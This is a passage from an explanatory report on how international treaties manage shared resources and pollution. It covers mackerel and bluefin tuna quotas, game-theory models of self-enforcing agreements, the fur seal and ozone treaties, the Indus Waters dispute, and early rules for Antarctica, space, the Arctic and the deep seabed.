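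In December 2025 Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes instead and gave themselves 79.45 percent of it. The agreement, published in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, runs through 2028, after which a party can leave on 12 months' notice. Side agreements raise Britain's share from 25.36 to 30.55 percent and reduce the other three parties' shares by between 1.35 and 2 percentage points each. The EU and Greenland are not parties. Scotland's fisheries minister told World Fishing that the coastal states' quotas would add up to about 107.5 percent of the total, compared with almost 118 percent without the deal.

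Even the scientific advice could be used to argue for a larger catch. The figure of 299,010 tonnes comes from a list of alternatives in the ICES advice. ICES put the chance that the stock would still be below the danger level in 2027 at 50 percent if fleets kept to the main advice, 57 percent at 299,010 tonnes, and 39 percent with no fishing. A minister may think an extra 125,000 tonnes of mackerel is worth seven percentage points of added risk. The EU kept to the lower figure, at least provisionally, and its industry says in Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* that the deal rewards countries for years of inflated quotas.

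Russia, which fishes mackerel mainly in international waters, set itself a 2026 quota of 67,548 tonnes. If the Scottish estimate was right, all the quotas added up to about 389,000 tonnes, more than twice the main advice. In June the other NEAFC members capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes, as Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports. Russia objected, and the others could not bind it, so they forbade their own vessels to refuel Russian boats that exceed the cap or to take fish from them at sea. The EU, Britain and Iceland also closed their ports to such catches, and the EU turned ships away over the summer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*.

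ICES doubled its recommended mackerel catch for 2027 to 352,938 tonnes because the spawning stock had risen back above the danger level, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*. In October 2026 all six coastal states accepted that total but did not agree on how to share it, according to the trade outlet Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. In November NEAFC adopted the same total, although Russia voted against it. NEAFC capped Russia's catch at 1,765 tonnes, with penalties for exceeding it, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. Both Russian caps are 0.5 percent of the total for the year.

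The states opposing Russia are not fully united. According to Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027*, the Faroe Islands has promised Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel for 2027 in exchange for cod and other fish in the Barents Sea. The six coastal states' own quotas for 2027 may also exceed the total catch they agreed on, even though agreement was relatively easy because the total had just gone up.

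### Bluefin tuna: a stock that came back

In 2007 few people would have expected the eastern Atlantic bluefin tuna fishery to become a success. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) set a catch limit of 29,500 tonnes that year. Its scientists had advised 15,000 or less and estimated the real catch at about 61,000. A single fish could sell for as much as a car, and purse seiners, which surround whole shoals with a net, were moving live tuna to fattening cages where nobody could count them properly. A panel of outside experts that ICCAT had appointed called the commission's management of the fishery "an international disgrace".

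Then Monaco proposed a ban on international trade in the species under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered wildlife, with a vote due in March 2010. In November 2009 ICCAT cut the 2010 quota from 19,950 tonnes to 13,500, and it later set the 2011 quota at 12,900. The CITES members rejected the ban by 68 votes to 20, with Japan leading the opposition, but the proposal had already put the fishing countries at risk of losing their best market if they set a weak quota.

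ICCAT also made the catch easier to trace. Since 2008 it has required a document to accompany each consignment from the boat through the cage to the buyer. Observers travel on the purse seiners, and cameras measure the tuna as they swim into the cages. Japan bought most of the catch, so one importing country could check a large part of the world trade. Smuggling continues, and in 2018 European police broke up a network that had been selling illegal bluefin through Spain. But smugglers by then had to forge papers, whereas ten years earlier they could have landed the fish without them.

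The stock rebuilt, helped by the luck of several good breeding years. ICCAT raised the quota in steps, and it now stands at 48,403 tonnes a year for 2026–2028, according to Baird Maritime's *Norway increases Atlantic bluefin tuna fishing quota for 2026*. Since 2022 ICCAT has calculated the quota with a management procedure, a formula based on measures of abundance. Scientists tested the formula in simulations before governments adopted it. With the formula in place, ministers no longer bargain over the total from scratch each time. Mackerel has no such procedure, but the four states have asked ICES to test one, including versions in which fleets catch 10, 20 or 30 percent more than advised every year.

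The bluefin fishery had an advantage partly because its members already had percentage shares when the crisis came. When the total catch limit was cut, everyone's quota fell automatically, and members could limit their arguments to small changes to the shares. Turkey has objected to its share, and Norway, where bluefin have reappeared, has negotiated an increase to 0.95 percent. Shares still cause trouble within countries. Spain set aside 233 tonnes in 2026 for boats that catch bluefin by accident, with a limit of one fish per trip. Masa reports in *Bluefin tuna quota* that small-scale fishermen in Cádiz find the limit senseless where tuna are plentiful.

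ICCAT could also act against outsiders, and in the 1990s it told members to stop importing bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose flags rogue vessels were using. The mackerel states had no comparable leverage over Iceland, which was fishing legally in its own zone. Importers also can't tell which mackerel were caught above the scientific advice when every government claims that its own quota is fair. All the region's mackerel, herring and blue whiting fisheries have lost their Marine Stewardship Council sustainability certificates, according to Fishnews' *ИКЕС повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*. This penalizes the fleets that kept to the advice as well as those that exceeded it.

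ICCAT's handling of sharks is a useful comparison because the members and procedures are the same as for tuna. Governments took 18 years to agree that crews should land sharks with their fins attached, which lets inspectors identify the species. Down To Earth's *Atlantic tuna commission agrees on shark finning rules* reports that the version they adopted in November 2026 still allows alternatives such as tying or tagging the loose fins, and that a compliance review found widespread failures in reporting shark catches. Nobody threatened the tuna fleets' main market over sharks, and shark fins have many possible buyers. But markets are not the whole explanation, because sharks also breed more slowly than tuna and often end up in the nets by accident.

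### The wider record

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated in its 2025 review that fleets were overfishing 35.5 percent of the world's marine stocks, up from about 10 percent in 1974. These figures cover national as well as shared stocks. Among the main commercial tunas, nearly all of them managed by international bodies like ICCAT, 87 percent of stocks were at sustainable levels, compared with 29 percent for deep-sea species. Stocks under international management can therefore be sustainable, but such management seems to work better for valuable fish that scientists study closely.

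Scores for the organisations themselves are lower. *Failing the High Seas* (2010), by Sarika Cullis-Suzuki and Daniel Pauly, gave 18 regional fisheries bodies an average of 57 percent for their rules and 49 percent for the state of their stocks. That was before the bluefin recovered, and newer results are mixed. In May 2026 the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission divided up a yellowfin quota of 436,867 tonnes, well below current catches of 489,742 tonnes, and brought long-standing objectors back into the scheme, according to Baird Maritime's *Europeche*. Speare-Cole's *Conservationists call for end to overfishing as experts issue zero-catch advice* reports that a government laboratory found most of the 2026 limits Britain had negotiated for the waters around it did not follow scientific advice.

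Many governments also pay their fleets to fish. Economists put fisheries subsidies at about $35 billion a year and estimate that some $22 billion of it, for such things as fuel and new boats, increases the capacity to catch fish. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect in September 2025 after two decades of negotiation, prohibits three kinds of support:

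- subsidies to vessels or operators that a responsible authority has found fishing illegally
- subsidies for fishing an overfished stock, unless the support or other measures serve to rebuild it
- subsidies for fishing on parts of the high seas where no regional body has authority

Members must also report more about their fleets and stocks, and a government that breaks the rules can face the organisation's dispute procedure. The agreement may change little for mackerel, because a stock counts as overfished only if the coastal state or the regional body recognises it as such, and either can point to a plan for rebuilding. The negotiators also left out a general ban on subsidies that build up fleets, because they couldn't agree on one. They gave themselves until September 2029, four years after the agreement took effect, to add fuller rules. If they miss that deadline, the agreement lapses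 unless members decide to keep it.

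## How can a treaty make staying in pay better than leaving?

Countries that ignored their bluefin quotas risked losing their best market, but ignoring the scientific advice on mackerel mostly just meant catching more fish. Governments designing a treaty can try to create a similar loss by restricting trade with outsiders, or they can offer payments. Economists have a simple model of how much an agreement can achieve without trade restrictions or payments.

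### A coalition of four

The economist Scott Barrett published an influential theory of self-enforcing environmental agreements in 1994. In a simplified version, each of twenty identical countries either acts against a shared problem or does nothing. Acting costs a country 10 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. A country therefore loses 7 by acting, although its action brings the twenty countries a total benefit of 60.

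Now suppose that some of them form a treaty and that its members jointly choose whatever is best for the membership.

| Countries acting | Payoff to each that acts | Payoff to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 19 | 47 | 57 |
| 20 | 50 | none left |

Three members would not act, since each would lose 1. Four would act and get 2 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop acting and the leaver's payoff falls from 2 to 0, so it stays. A fifth country would get 5 by joining but 12 by staying out, so it stays out. The treaty ends up with four members, although full cooperation would give each country 50.

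All twenty countries could sign and promise to stop acting if anyone leaves, but the threat would not be credible. If they carried it out, leaving would cut a country's payoff from 50 to 0. But once a country had left, the other nineteen would get 47 each by continuing to act and 0 by stopping, so they would continue, and the leaver would get 57. A threat is credible only if the countries that made it would still want to carry it out after someone leaves. The small treaty meets this condition. If one member left, the remaining three would want to stop, because they would get less by acting than by stopping.

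Grim trigger, the rule of never cooperating again after a breach, has the same weakness when many countries use it. In a repeated version of this game, patient countries can sustain a treaty among twenty if they all expect one departure to end it. But if one country left, the other nineteen would have a strong reason to restart the treaty without it right away, because each would gain 47.

In the model, the largest group that holds together is also the smallest group for which acting is worthwhile. Unfortunately, that group shrinks as the benefit of each action rises.

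| Benefit of each act to each country | Stable membership | Payoff to each country if all twenty act | Share of the total possible gain the treaty achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17 | 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 4 | 50 | 20% |
| 6 | 2 | 110 | 10% |

Treaties attract many members when there is little to gain and few when there is a lot, a pattern economists call the paradox of international agreements. Downs and colleagues similarly found that states comply best with shallow treaties, though here the difficulty is getting countries to join at all.

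Real diplomacy is more complicated than a model in which identical countries make a single yes-or-no choice, and the model's results change with its assumptions. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* reports that stable treaties in the literature's basic model have no more than three members. Adding trade in fuel and other goods can make them much larger, but the paper finds that emissions do not fall correspondingly. Nearly every state in the world belongs to the ozone treaty, both because that problem was different and because its negotiators changed the payoffs.

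### Payments and trade bans

A side payment is money, goods or access given to a party in return for joining or complying. In the example, an outsider loses 7 by acting, but its act is worth 12 to the four members together, so they could pay it 7 and still come out ahead. But when countries are identical, each would rather receive a side payment than help fund one. If one of the four members quit, each extra act would still be worth 9 to the other three, so the quitter could expect an offer too.

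Payments work better when countries differ. Suppose that acting costs a country 10, and that each country's action is worth 12 to each of two rich countries but only 1 to each of the others. The rich countries will act without being paid, because they gain more than they spend. A poor country loses 9 by acting, and either rich country could pay it 9 and still be better off. A rich country gains nothing by posing as poor if everyone can see which countries are rich. The threat to stop paying a country that stops acting is also credible, because carrying it out saves the payer money.

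Trade restrictions work by making it worse to stay outside a treaty. In the example of twenty identical countries, suppose that trade between any two of them is worth 1 to each and that treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders. If ten countries are in, an eleventh gets 14 by joining and 20 by staying out. If nineteen are in, the last gets 50 by joining and 38 by staying out. Countries prefer to stay out when there are fewer than thirteen members and to join when there are more. This is one reason negotiators often write that a treaty takes effect only after a minimum number of ratifications.

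Cutting off trade also costs the countries that do it. If the outsider refuses to give in, each member loses 1 and gets nothing for it, so members may quietly go on trading. The threat is easier to believe when members want the ban for its own sake. If outsiders can make the restricted product and sell it to members, the members' own manufacturers will lobby to keep it out. (Access to advanced chips might play a similar part in an agreement on AI.)

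### Fur seals

In 1911 four governments used both methods to save the North Pacific fur seal. The seals spend most of the year at sea and gather each summer on a few islands to breed. Most bred on the Pribilof Islands in the Bering Sea, which the United States had bought with Alaska in 1867. Smaller herds bred on Russia's Commander Islands and on Robben Island, which Japan held after its war with Russia in 1904–05.

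Male seals keep large harems, so hunters on land could take young males that would not have bred anyway and leave the females alone. Hunters at sea couldn't tell the sexes apart. They killed many nursing females, whose pups then starved on the islands, and many of the seals they shot sank before anyone could retrieve them. In 1894 sealers took more than 60,000 skins at sea. For Canadian and Japanese crews with no breeding islands of their own, hunting at sea was almost the only way to get skins.

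The United States tried several other remedies first. It seized Canadian schooners in the Bering Sea, but in 1893 an arbitration tribunal in Paris ruled that it had no right to. The tribunal set up a 60-mile protected zone around the Pribilofs and a closed season, but these bound only the United States and Britain, which handled Canada's foreign affairs. Japanese schooners could therefore still hunt as close as three miles from the islands. In 1897 Congress banned American citizens from sealing at sea, which left more seals for sealers from other countries. The United States, Japan and Russia signed a treaty that year, but it could not take effect unless Britain joined, and Britain disapproved, according to the archive entry for the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*.

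By 1910 the fur seal herd was so small that the trip was still worthwhile for only a few Canadian schooners, which made it cheaper to buy Canada out. In February 1911 the United States and Britain agreed on terms that would take effect only once Japan and Russia had accepted similar ones. All four countries signed in July.

Their treaty, the *Convention Respecting Measures for the Preservation and Protection of the Fur Seals*, banned the killing, capture or pursuit of fur seals at sea north of the 30th parallel. In return, the owners of the islands shared what they killed on land:

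- the United States gave 15 percent of its skins to Canada and 15 percent to Japan
- Russia did the same
- Japan gave 10 percent of its skins to each of the other three

*International Convention—Fur Seals* (1911), the official American text, also covered years with few skins to share. The United States paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each in advance, to be recovered later in skins. Each year it also guaranteed each of them at least 1,000 skins, or $10,000 if the United States stopped the killing altogether. If the herd fell below 100,000, the United States could suspend both the killing and the payments. Canada and Japan therefore had their own reason to want a large herd.

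To discourage outsiders from sending ships, the parties closed their ports to sealers working at sea and banned imports of skins without an official mark showing that they came from a legal hunt on land. Nearly all the world's sealskins went to London for dressing and sale, so an outsider would have had trouble finding a buyer. The parties also agreed to patrol. The treaty still allowed Indigenous hunters to take seals at sea from canoes without firearms.

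An American census of the Pribilof herd in 1912 counted about 216,000 seals. By 1940 the official estimate was above two million, although it relied partly on assumed growth rates rather than a full count. Crews were then killing around 60,000 seals a year on the islands, so Canada and Japan each received about 9,000 skins without sending ships to hunt seals.

Japan gave notice in October 1940 that it would leave, and the treaty ended a year later. The Japanese government complained that the growing seal herd was eating fish that Japanese crews wanted, and Japan's share of the skins made up for less and less of that loss. Relations with the United States had also collapsed over Japan's war in China, and a few thousand sealskins mattered little by comparison. The treaty had lasted almost thirty years, about twice its minimum term.

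In 1957 the United States, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union signed a successor treaty, the *Interim Convention on Conservation of North Pacific Fur Seals*. It again banned commercial sealing at sea, restored the 15 percent shares for Canada and Japan, and set up a joint commission and research programme. A version in the compendium of the US government's Marine Mammal Commission let the Soviet Union suspend killing and sharing if its Commander Islands herd fell below 50,000. Good incentives did not prevent American managers from making a scientific mistake. They thought a smaller herd would breed faster, and between 1956 and 1968 hunters killed about 300,000 females. The herd shrank and the expected increase never came. The convention lapsed in 1984, after animal-welfare groups had turned American opinion against the hunt and the Senate did not approve an extension.

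### The ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol needed almost every country to take part, while the fur seal treaty needed only four. The protocol controls chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The original text required industrialised countries to cut CFCs by half by the end of the century.

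In the terms of Barrett's model, some countries' own benefit from cutting CFCs exceeded their own cost, so they did not face a prisoner's dilemma. An American government study in 1988 estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion by 2165, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, the estimated benefits were more than $1.3 trillion. The rich countries mainly had to make sure that others did not undo their work by making CFCs themselves.

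American CFC producers also came to support a treaty. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had resisted regulation for years, but by 1986 American producers expected Congress to restrict them, and they preferred limits that would bind their European competitors too. Large chemical companies were also better placed than small ones to develop substitutes, which cost several times as much as CFCs and would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. A treaty was easier for these companies to support because it would create a market for their new products.

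Starting in 1990, the Montreal Protocol banned members from importing CFCs from non-members. It later banned them from exporting CFCs to non-members and from importing non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out but followed the rules could be exempted. South Korea, which exported cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. The ban was credible because producers in member countries did not want to lose sales to producers in non-member countries.

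China and India had large home markets and feared the ban less. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage, and they refused to join until someone paid for the change. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra cost of switching to substitutes. These countries also got ten more years to comply. The fund began with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992. Donors and recipients have equal seats on the committee that runs the fund.

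When Russia announced in 1995 that it could not stop producing the chemicals on time, the other parties restricted its exports of them while also arranging foreign money to close its factories. The factories stopped production in 2000.

The parties can also tighten the schedule without negotiating a new treaty. If consensus fails, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries can speed up the cuts for chemicals already listed. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, with no objection procedure like those that weakened the whaling and fishing treaties. In 1990 the parties turned the 50 percent cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrialised countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

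Downs and colleagues had a point that the 1987 text was shallow, but the treaty became much deeper as substitutes improved. It combined trade limits, payments and better technology, so, as with the tanker rules, we can't tell from its history how much each contributed. The trade ban is especially hard to assess because countries rarely have to carry out a threat that works.

The parties amended the treaty in Kigali in 2016 to deal with a side effect of replacing CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had taken their place in many uses, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the UN office that serves the treaty, almost all parties have met their first targets, and world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. Funding is falling, though. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion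 Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated the need for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. Governments had provided a record $965 million for the previous three years, but in November 2026 they settled on $695 million, of which the Ozone Secretariat notes that only $360 million is new.

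The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries, had almost none of these features. It did not restrict trade with outsiders, and its funds for developing countries did not pay them to accept limits, because they had none. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess plus 30 percent in the next period, but it could refuse to join that period. The United States never ratified the protocol, and Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, left in 2012 without paying anything. The remaining countries all met their targets for 2008–2012, several by buying credits, and their total emissions fell largely because factories in eastern Europe had closed in the 1990s. Copying the ozone treaty would have been difficult because fossil fuels had no cheap substitute and most of the companies that sold them had nothing to gain from a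 ban. Producing almost anything also uses fossil fuel, so a ban on trade with outsiders would have been expensive for members. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target, and the United States has still withdrawn from it. World emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, nearly the same as the year before, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026).

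### Illegal CFC-11

The ozone treaty required every country to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. The gas was once common in insulating foam, and old foam still leaks it, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US atmospheric agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had instead risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, since 2012. No government had reported any new production.

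Scientists estimated CFC-11 emissions from air samples. The atmosphere held about 5 million tonnes of CFC-11, and about one-fiftieth of it breaks down each year, so with no emissions the total should fall by about 100,000 tonnes a year. If it falls by only 50,000, emissions must be about 50,000, and if the fall slows to 35,000, emissions must have risen to about 65,000. The real calculation also has to account for changes in air circulation, which can look like a change in emissions.

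Worldwide averages can't show where CFC-11 emissions come from, so scientists used stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where the wind sometimes blows from China. In 2019 they traced an increase of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That was 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. They couldn't locate the source of the rest, partly because much of the world has no stations nearby. The Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

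China inspected factories, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes a year, close to their level before the rise. The outcome is encouraging, but the case was easy in some respects. The cheats were companies breaking Chinese law, so their government could end the violation without giving up a policy of its own. Also, more than five years passed between the start of the rise and the publication of evidence for it. In the repeated game, a delay that long would tempt all but the most patient governments to cheat.

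Something similar may be happening with HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making another refrigerant. Measured emissions are well above what governments report. The Ozone Secretariat reports that at their November 2026 meeting, the parties encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily but failed to agree on new monitoring stations or stronger action against illegal trade.

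The ozone layer is recovering, and countries have phased out 99.5 percent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment, the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of the year.

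The ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, mainly because unusually strong winds trapped cold air over Antarctica. A NASA scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

An old exemption may matter more than one bad year. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other products, assuming that only 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) re-examined that assumption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and that about 3.6 percent now escapes. At current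 rates, the leaks would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, even if every country complied with the treaty.

### Rivers divided between enemies

Unlike the seal and ozone treaties, the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 was designed to require as little cooperation as possible between India and Pakistan. The partition of British India in 1947 had left Pakistan's canals dependent on rivers that flowed through India, and in April 1948 an Indian province shut off some of the water for several weeks. The World Bank first hoped that the two countries would run the basin as a single system. When that proved hopeless, it suggested dividing the rivers between them.

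India got the three eastern rivers, the Ravi, Beas and Sutlej. Pakistan got most of the use of the three western rivers, the Indus, Jhelum and Chenab, which carry about 80 percent of the basin's water. Many of Pakistan's farms had relied on the eastern rivers, so it needed new dams and canals to bring them water from the western ones. A fund of about $900 million, mostly from Western governments and the World Bank, paid for them. India contributed $174 million, according to The Tribune's *Indias national interests at heart of Indus Treaty debate, says analyst*.

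Outside money made it possible to divide the rivers between India and Pakistan under the Indus Waters Treaty, because neither country would have paid the whole cost of separating the two water systems. Once the canals were built, each country could use its own rivers without needing much from the other. A joint commission exchanged data and inspected works. The treaty survived the wars of 1965 and 1971 and the fighting at Kargil in 1999.

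The separation was incomplete, however, because the western rivers reach Pakistan through territory that India controls. The treaty lets India build hydroelectric plants there if they store very little water. The two countries have argued for years about how much storage the Kishanganga and Ratle plants need. In 2022 the World Bank appointed a neutral expert at India's request and a court of arbitration at Pakistan's. India objects to the parallel proceedings and does not recognise the court.

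On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 civilians at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The next day India placed the treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan "credibly and irrevocably abjures its support for cross-border terrorism" (quoted in Khan, 2026, *The river in between*). The treaty has no withdrawal clause and ends only if both countries ratify a new one, so India had little choice but to invent such a status if it wanted to act alone.

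On 31 August 2026 the court ruled unanimously that the treaty remains in force and that India's reasons did not justify suspending it. India called the decision legally invalid and said the treaty would stay in abeyance, according to News On AIR's *New Delhi rejects Court of Arbitration award on Indus Water Treaty* (2026). Pakistan took the ruling to the UN Security Council. By the end of October neither side had changed its position.

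Pakistan is in a weak position to enforce the treaty because it lies downstream and cannot withhold water in return. It has said that it would treat any diversion of its water as an act of war, but carrying out that threat would be terribly dangerous because both countries have nuclear weapons. India's restraint has also depended on its having too few dams on the western rivers to hold back much of their flow. Its suspension of the treaty has therefore so far deprived Pakistan mainly of river data and warnings of releases. Leaving will become more valuable to India as it builds more storage. The court has forbidden India to pour concrete for certain parts of the Ratle plant until 90 days after the neutral expert's final decision, which is expected around July 2027, according to Pakistan Times' *Pakistan rejects India’s objections to Indus Waters Treaty arbitration ruling*. India says it is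 not bound by that order either.

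## Is it easier to agree before the stakes are known?

Some negotiators would rather write the rules before anyone has built anything, to avoid a problem like the one with India's dams. Governments have tried early rules for Antarctica, outer space, the central Arctic Ocean and the deep seabed.

### Signing before anyone knows who will win

In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young asks why states create institutions for some cross-border problems but not for other, seemingly similar ones. One answer in this field is the "veil of uncertainty", the idea that a government that can't tell whether it will gain or lose from a rule has a reason to want a fair one.

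Suppose two countries might one day mine a deposit worth 100, and each has an even chance of developing the better technology. Without a rule, the leader takes the whole deposit but spends 20 defending its claim, so it ends up with 80 and the other country gets nothing. A rule could give each country 50. Before they know who will lead, each expects 40 without the rule and 50 with it, so both sign. Once they know, the leader refuses because it would get 80 without the rule. It would still accept a deal that gave it more than 80, so a late agreement is possible, but it would leave the other country with less than 20.

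Early on, there is also no industry to lobby against a rule and no army that relies on what it restricts. By contrast, the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, came when the United States already had the bomb.

But uncertainty only helps get the treaty signed. Once the leader in the example knows it is ahead, it can gain 30 percent of the deposit's value by leaving, which is 30 in the example. If it would lose 10 in trade and goodwill by leaving, it will stay as long as the deposit is worth less than about 33. Such a treaty could last for decades simply because the deposit never turned out to be worth much.

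Early rules may also cover the wrong things. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge observed that a new technology is easy to control when nobody knows what harm it will do, and hard to control once they know. Governments banned gas shells and bombing from balloons in 1899, but their armies still used gas and bomber aircraft in the First World War.

### Antarctica

When the parties to the Antarctic Treaty signed it, they knew what was in dispute but not what it was worth. Seven countries claimed parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised nobody's claims but reserved the right to make their own. These nine countries, along with Belgium, Japan and South Africa, had taken part in a joint research programme in Antarctica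 in 1957–58. All twelve signed the treaty in December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961, according to NTI's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959).

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves the territorial claims undecided. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) describes this as protecting every party's position. States therefore no longer gain a legal advantage by setting up a base on disputed ground. The treaty also bans military bases, manoeuvres, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, though soldiers may support scientific work.

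The original parties to the Antarctic Treaty, and other parties that do substantial research in Antarctica, can send inspectors to any station at any time. American inspectors visited Soviet stations in 1964, even though the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors at home. Access was easier to grant in Antarctica because the research stations held few military secrets.

The Antarctic Treaty did not cover mining. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, the parties spent six years negotiating a minerals convention, which they adopted in 1988. The convention would have allowed mining in any area that a commission agreed by consensus to open. Australia and France refused to ratify it in 1989, which was enough to stop it. An Argentine ship had just leaked fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had run aground in Alaska. The price of oil had also fallen by more than half since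 the start of the decade, and nobody had found a deposit in Antarctica worth mining.

In 1991 the parties to the Antarctic Treaty agreed to ban all mineral activity except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, though people often say it ends in 2048. Until then, every party with voting rights must agree to lift it. From 2048, any of them can call a review conference, but a change would still need ratification by three-quarters of the voting parties, including all 26 that had that status in 1991. Binding rules on mining would also have to be in force. If a change adopted at the conference has not taken effect within three years, a state can leave by giving two years' notice. The early ban therefore put the burden of persuading everyone else on states that want to mine, when it would otherwise have fallen on those that want to stop mining.

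### Outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 copied parts of the Antarctic Treaty. It bans national claims to the Moon and other celestial bodies, and it bans military bases and weapons tests on them. States may not put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. But the treaty allows conventional weapons in orbit, attacks on satellites from the ground, and nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target. It also provides no way to inspect a satellite.

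Neither superpower gave up much by banning bombs in orbit. An orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times, and it is harder to maintain and less accurate than a missile in a silo. The Soviet Union deployed a missile designed to enter orbit and come down before completing a circuit. American officials decided that its tests did not break the treaty because the test missiles carried no nuclear warheads.

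States showed less restraint with weapons that were more useful and that the treaty did not ban. The United States, the Soviet Union, China and India have all tested weapons against satellites, and China's test in 2007 left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Such a weapon would test the treaty more seriously than the old orbiting bombs did, because one explosion could disable many of the satellites that American forces depend on.

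The treaty also doesn't say clearly whether a company may keep what it mines in space. A 1979 agreement would have put mining on the Moon under international control, but no major space power ratified it. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract.

### The central Arctic Ocean

The international waters around the North Pole span about 2.8 million square kilometres. Ice used to cover them all year, but in some recent summers as much as 40 percent has been open water. In 2018 ten parties agreed not to fish there commercially until scientists know enough to manage a fishery. Five have coasts around the area: Canada, Norway, Russia, the United States, and Denmark on behalf of Greenland and the Faroe Islands. The other five, China, the EU, Iceland, Japan and South Korea, might have sent fleets. The parties run a joint research programme and may allow small exploratory catches.

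The agreement took effect in June 2021 and runs until June 2037. After that, it renews automatically every five years unless a party objects, so a single country can end it. In the Donut Hole, many of the same countries had stopped fishing only after the pollock were nearly gone. They acted earlier in the Arctic, but they also gave up very little. Scientists on an icebreaker that drifted across the ocean in 2019–20 found hardly any fish.

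### The deep seabed

Deep-sea mining is the best test of what happens to early rules when people start to expect a profit. Parts of the Pacific floor are covered with nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed treating the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of humankind. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted the idea. No state can claim that seabed or its minerals, and the convention's members must share the economic benefits fairly (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026*, 2026). The International Seabed Authority (ISA) decides who may explore and mine there.

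By 1982, however, it was fairly clear which countries would gain most from seabed mining. American, European and Japanese companies had spent the 1970s testing equipment. The United States refused to sign the convention because it objected to rules that would have limited production and made companies share their technology. Congress had already passed a law in 1980 that let American companies mine the seabed in international waters while the talks continued. In 1994, after interest in mining had faded, other governments rewrote the rules to meet most of the industrial countries' objections. The United States signed the revision, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention.

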